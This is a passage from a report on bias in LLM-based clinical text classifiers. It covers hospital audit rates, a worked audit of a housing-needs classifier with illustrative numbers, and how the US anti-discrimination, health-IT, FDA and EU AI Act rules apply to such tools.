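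The results for homelessness are still difficult to reconcile. In the test by Omar and colleagues, models directed unhoused patients to more urgent care, while in the UT Southwestern test, homelessness lowered patients' priority. This may be because the models assessed patients individually in the first test but had to choose between two in the second. A model might recommend urgent care for a homeless patient when nobody else has to wait, but put someone else first when it has to choose. Vohra and Ravikiran compared rating with ranking, but they varied patients' names, not their housing, so their audit can't show whether this explains the homelessness results. A direct test would have the same models assess the same cases individually and in pairs, with and without a mention of homelessness, and compare the answers with the patients' later outcomes.

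## Who audits clinical classifiers, and what the rules require

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far, often on public data and on models that no hospital was using for the task. A hospital can't rely on those results for its own classifier, because its notes, its prompt and even its server can change the outcome. Somebody has to test the classifier where it runs, and American law leaves this largely to hospitals. From late December 2026, the law is also due to stop requiring the makers of hospital record software to give users the facts such a test would start from.

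### How often anyone checks

Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models that predict heart disease or the severity of COVID-19. These models were not text classifiers. None of the papers reported a fairness metric, such as the difference in recall between groups, though comparing a general measure such as AUC between the sexes or between races was "somewhat common". But researchers rarely discussed what the differences meant for patients, and many lacked the data to do more. In 13 of the 14 heart disease papers with information on race or ethnicity, one racial or ethnic group made up more than half of the participants.

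Researchers have no agreed way to test medical LLMs for bias, according to *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Rao, Boutrous and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a large review. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that fairness research on clinical AI covers few patient traits and seldom involves clinicians.

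Hospitals check their models more than the research papers suggest. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey to show that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and most of those got models from the maker of their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with strong finances and hospitals in larger groups were more likely to have run local checks.

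Practice may have improved since 2023. But the hospitals were describing their own work, and "checked for bias" could mean anything from comparing recall between groups, with confidence intervals, to looking briefly at how many men and women a model flagged.

### An audit of one classifier

Suppose a hospital wants an LLM to flag notes that mention a housing problem, so that a social worker can call the patient. An audit before release could go as follows:

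1. Name the decision and the harm. Here the decision is whom to call, and the main harm is a patient in need who gets no call.
2. Fix the configuration: the model version, the prompt, the settings and any keyword search that runs before the model. Test all of it together, because a patient whose note the keyword search skips never reaches the LLM.
3. Set the limits before anyone sees results, and name the person who can stop the release. The hospital might require a recall of at least 0.70 in every group, a recall gap of no more than 10 points and a PPV of at least 0.60.
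4. Draw notes from each patient group, including notes that the classifier did not flag.
5. Have clinicians re-label them without seeing the classifier's answers.
6. Compare recall, false positive rates and PPV between groups.
7. Run counterfactual tests on the same configuration, with repeated runs of unchanged notes to measure the instability floor.
8. Release the classifier, repair it, or keep staff reading the notes of any group for which it fails.

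Without the third step, a team that finds a 12-point gap will be tempted to call it acceptable. The limits also need a rule for inconclusive results. If the interval for one group's recall runs from 0.60 to 0.85, the classifier hasn't met a floor of 0.70, and the hospital should label more notes before it releases anything.

### The cost in re-labelled notes

Most of the expense is clinicians' reading time. Suppose the hospital compares patients who need an interpreter with those who don't. Each group has 10,000 notes a year, one per patient, and the classifier flags 500 notes in each group. Clinicians read every flagged note, every unflagged note that contains a housing word such as "shelter" or "evicted", and a random 1,000 of the rest. The table gives invented results for one group.

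| Notes | Number | Read | True cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Not flagged, with a housing word | 500 | 500 | 80 |
| Not flagged, without a housing word | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2 |

Two cases in 1,000 suggest about 18 among the 9,000. The classifier therefore missed roughly 98 cases, and its recall is 400 / 498, or 0.80. Because this extrapolates from only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the last row is wide, from about 2 cases to 65, which puts recall between 0.73 and 0.83. That range shows that the classifier meets a floor of 0.70, but not that it meets a floor of 0.75.

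With a simple random sample, clinicians would have to read about 4,900 notes in each group, instead of 2,000, to get an interval this narrow. The 1,000 randomly sampled notes also protect against a poor list of housing words. If notes tend to describe patients in one group as "staying with family" and the list omits that phrase, more of that group's missed cases will fall in the last row, where the random sample can still catch some of them.

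Reading 4,000 notes for the two groups takes 200 hours at three minutes a note. Having a second reader check every fifth note adds 40 hours, for a total of about six weeks of full-time work. The counterfactual test is much cheaper. Running 400 notes in two versions, five times each, produces 4,000 answers. This costs less than $40 at the price Wang, Kabir and colleagues reported for a small OpenAI model, which was under one US cent per passage.

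### After release

When a vendor replaces the model, the hospital can run the new version on the notes it has already labelled, and clinicians need to read only the newly flagged notes that nobody has read. When the hospital changes its note template, the old notes no longer resemble the new ones, so clinicians have to label a fresh sample. They also need to label a fresh sample if the team used the old notes to improve the prompt.

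Between audits, the hospital can track the share of each group's notes that the classifier flags, which requires no labelling. In the example, the classifier is expected to flag about 42 of one group's 833 monthly notes. Chance alone would produce a count of 25 or lower in less than 1% of months. But a drop that large could also come from a real fall in need, a new template or a change to the model, so the hospital would need to read notes before treating the drop as evidence of bias.

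The hospital should also record who received a call, because the service can be unequal even when the classifier has equal recall across groups, for example if the social worker has no interpreter.

### What changes when the classifier is an LLM

Chen and Alsentzer (2025), in *Redefining Bias Audits for Generative AI in Health Care*, argue that audits designed for risk scores miss faults in LLMs. A risk score is usually a fixed formula with one output and one purpose, so a single comparison of error rates covers much of what can go wrong. An LLM can do many jobs, and changing its prompt can create a new classifier that nobody has audited, as when the children's ward copies the housing prompt and adds a sentence about school.

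The set-up also matters to an audit, because Young and Matthews found that the same model can give different answers on a different server. If an LLM writes an explanation along with its category and staff read it, the audit has to cover the explanation's wording too, since it may describe some patients in stigmatizing language even when the category is right.

An outsider can't judge an audit without knowing what the team tested. In 2025, Gallifant and colleagues published TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist of 19 main items and 50 sub-items for studies of LLMs in medicine. It covers classification among other tasks, and the items that apply depend on the study's design and task. TRIPOD-LLM sets reporting standards but no pass mark, so a team could report a recall gap of 30 points and still comply fully.

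### How the laws apply to different classifiers

Four sets of rules could require someone to check for bias, but each leaves out some text classifiers. The table shows how the rules probably apply to three classifiers.

| Classifier | US anti-discrimination rule on care tools | US rule on record software, until its repeal | US medical device law | EU AI Act, high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
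| Sets triage levels | Applies | Applies if built into certified software | Probably applies | Apply |
| Lists patients for a social worker | Unclear | Applies if built into certified software | Probably doesn't apply | Usually don't apply |
| Codes reports for a cancer registry | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Usually don't apply |

### The US anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every American hospital. The regulation that implements it, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), has a section on "patient care decision support tools". It imposes three duties on hospitals and other covered organisations:

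- They must not use such tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" any of those traits.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The second and third duties have applied since May 2025. The rule defines a tool broadly, as anything "automated or non-automated" that supports clinical decisions. This includes triage flowcharts and tools that determine who is eligible for certain care, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A list for a social worker may or may not count as clinical. Coding for a cancer registry and sorting patients for a research study do not support decisions about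 a patient's care, though the general ban on discrimination still covers federally funded research. A vendor that only sells software to hospitals usually has no duty under the rule.

The second duty is hard to apply to text. A calculator with a box for race clearly has an input that measures race, but it's less clear whether a nursing note counts as such an input. Nearly every note gives the patient's age and sex, so on a wide reading almost every text classifier qualifies. On a narrow reading, a hospital that deleted explicit mentions of race could leave its classifier off the list, even though Adam and colleagues found that models can often infer race from the rest of the note. The first duty would still apply to that classifier. The regulation doesn't define reasonable efforts for these tools, and it doesn't require a hospital to measure recall or publish anything.

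In October 2025, a federal court also narrowed the protection by striking down the parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed in June 2026 that it can't enforce those parts, but it continues to enforce the rest. A hospital whose software worked as unevenly for gender-expansive patients as the detectors that Xue and colleagues tested would therefore face little risk of enforcement under this regulation.

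In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced a second change in *HHS Restores Title VI's Promise of Equal Protection for All*. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the HHS regulations under Title VI used to cover conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as a discriminatory purpose. The new rule removed the provisions on effect and came into force immediately, without a public consultation.

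Most of the bias in this report is an unintended effect, as when a classifier misses more Black patients because staff under-record their housing problems. Section 1557 borrows the enforcement mechanisms of Title VI and other laws, but it has a separate regulation on decision tools. It is unsettled how far the July rule weakens that regulation. The rule doesn't directly affect protections against discrimination by sex, age or disability, which Title VI doesn't cover.

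Enforcement was doubtful even before these changes. Ahead of the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that HHS's intentions had become less clear after a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance.

### Transparency rules for record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies the software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

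From January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 required certified software with a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks and how well it worked. People in the field call this information a model card. Software makers also had to manage the risks of these tools. The rule's definition of a predictive tool explicitly included one that produces a "classification", according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The facts were meant to help users judge whether a tool was fair as well as accurate, and HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the use of demographic data and of social determinants of health among them.

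In October 2026, ONC issued a rule called HTI-5 that removes the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC had originally proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification requirements. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

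ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its scheduled publication on 28 October, except for a few parts that take effect on 1 January 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the change to decision tools under the earlier date. In early December, the old duty therefore still applied, with about three weeks remaining.

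Even at its strongest, the disclosure duty covered only tools within certified software. It didn't cover an LLM that a hospital had set up itself on a separate server, or a cancer registry's classifier. It also didn't require any particular level of performance. A hospital can still require a vendor to disclose the same facts by contract, and a large hospital group probably has the bargaining power to insist.

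### The line between devices and exempt software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January, interprets the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

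- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's notes.
- It supports a clinician's decision without taking it over.
- The clinician can review the basis for each recommendation.

A text classifier easily meets the first two. Triage is likely to fail the third, because software that issues time-critical directives should expect device regulation, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. The training organisation CITI Program notes that tools for patients and caregivers generally count as devices too. A symptom checker like the ones Wong had in mind would therefore usually fall under FDA rules, even if the same model in a doctor's office did not.

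The guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version towards software that gives a single answer. The FDA won't enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support CDS Software Guidance* (2026). That helps classifiers, which typically return one category, but perhaps not where clinicians could reasonably choose between two urgency levels.

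The fourth condition is the hardest for LLMs to meet. A fluent explanation may appear to give the basis for a recommendation but omit the influence of race, as Ahsan and Wallace found, so a clinician could review it and find nothing wrong.

None of the four conditions requires the software to work equally well for different patients, so a classifier can have a large recall gap and still be exempt. Housing lists and cancer registry codes are even further outside the FDA's authority, since nobody uses them to diagnose or treat a patient.

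### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is more explicit about bias than any of the American rules. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must sufficiently represent the people on whom the system will be used. Hospitals must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

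A text classifier can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act mainly if it is used for emergency patient triage or is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval under EU device law. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs that approval. The Act does not cover systems built only for scientific research. Its high-risk duties usually would not apply to a cancer registry's classifier, or to a social worker's call list unless a public authority used it to decide who qualifies for essential services.

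Under the Act as originally written, these duties were to start in August 2026 for the uses it names, such as triage, and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The date that applies to a given developer depends on the amended text.

The Act doesn't set a maximum recall gap. A developer could examine its data thoroughly, record the biases it found, take appropriate measures to reduce the gap, and still sell a classifier that misses more cases in one group.

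### Arguments over stricter duties

The case for stricter duties is that patients and hospitals lack information about classifiers. A patient who gets no call doesn't know that a classifier processed the note, and a hospital doesn't know whose notes the classifier was trained on unless the vendor discloses it. The California Attorney General (2026), in a letter about ONC's proposal, compared model cards to nutrition labels. Nong and colleagues' survey supports the argument, since fewer than half of the hospitals with predictive models had checked them for bias when their vendors weren't required to help.

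ONC argued that the model cards had not worked. It had no public evidence that they had improved care, for example by leading hospitals to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data, Healthcare Dive reports. This lack of evidence is a weaker argument than it sounds, because the requirement was less than a year old when ONC made its proposal in 2025, and hospitals have little reason to announce that they bought a bad tool. ONC does have a point that disclosure alone doesn't test an algorithm. Its estimate of about $1.5 billion in savings covers the whole rule, not just the model cards, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

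Small hospitals have a stronger case for objecting to the cost. A large hospital group can afford six weeks of a clinician's time, but for a rural hospital it is a serious burden. Small hospitals also see too few patients to measure recall precisely. If a hospital sees 1,000 patients from a group each year and 50 of them lack secure housing, the margin of error on recall is about 11 percentage points even if clinicians read every note. If a law required each hospital to prove equal recall, small ones couldn't comply on any budget. It would make more sense to require the vendor to run one audit on notes pooled from many customers, and to ask each hospital only for a short check that its own templates don't break the classifier.

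Vendors may object that their prompts and training data are trade secrets. Trade secrecy is a reason to limit what they disclose about how a classifier works, but a poor reason to withhold its error rates, which an auditor can measure from the outputs alone.

Privacy is a harder problem, because nobody can compare groups without recording who belongs to them. Patients may not want a hospital to hold their ethnicity or gender identity, especially for software they have never heard of. The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data when it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, under conditions that include deleting it afterwards. Publishing audit results can also expose patients. A table showing that a rural hospital missed two of its three homeless Somali patients could identify all three to their neighbours, so small hospitals may have to send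 such counts to a pooled audit instead of publishing them.
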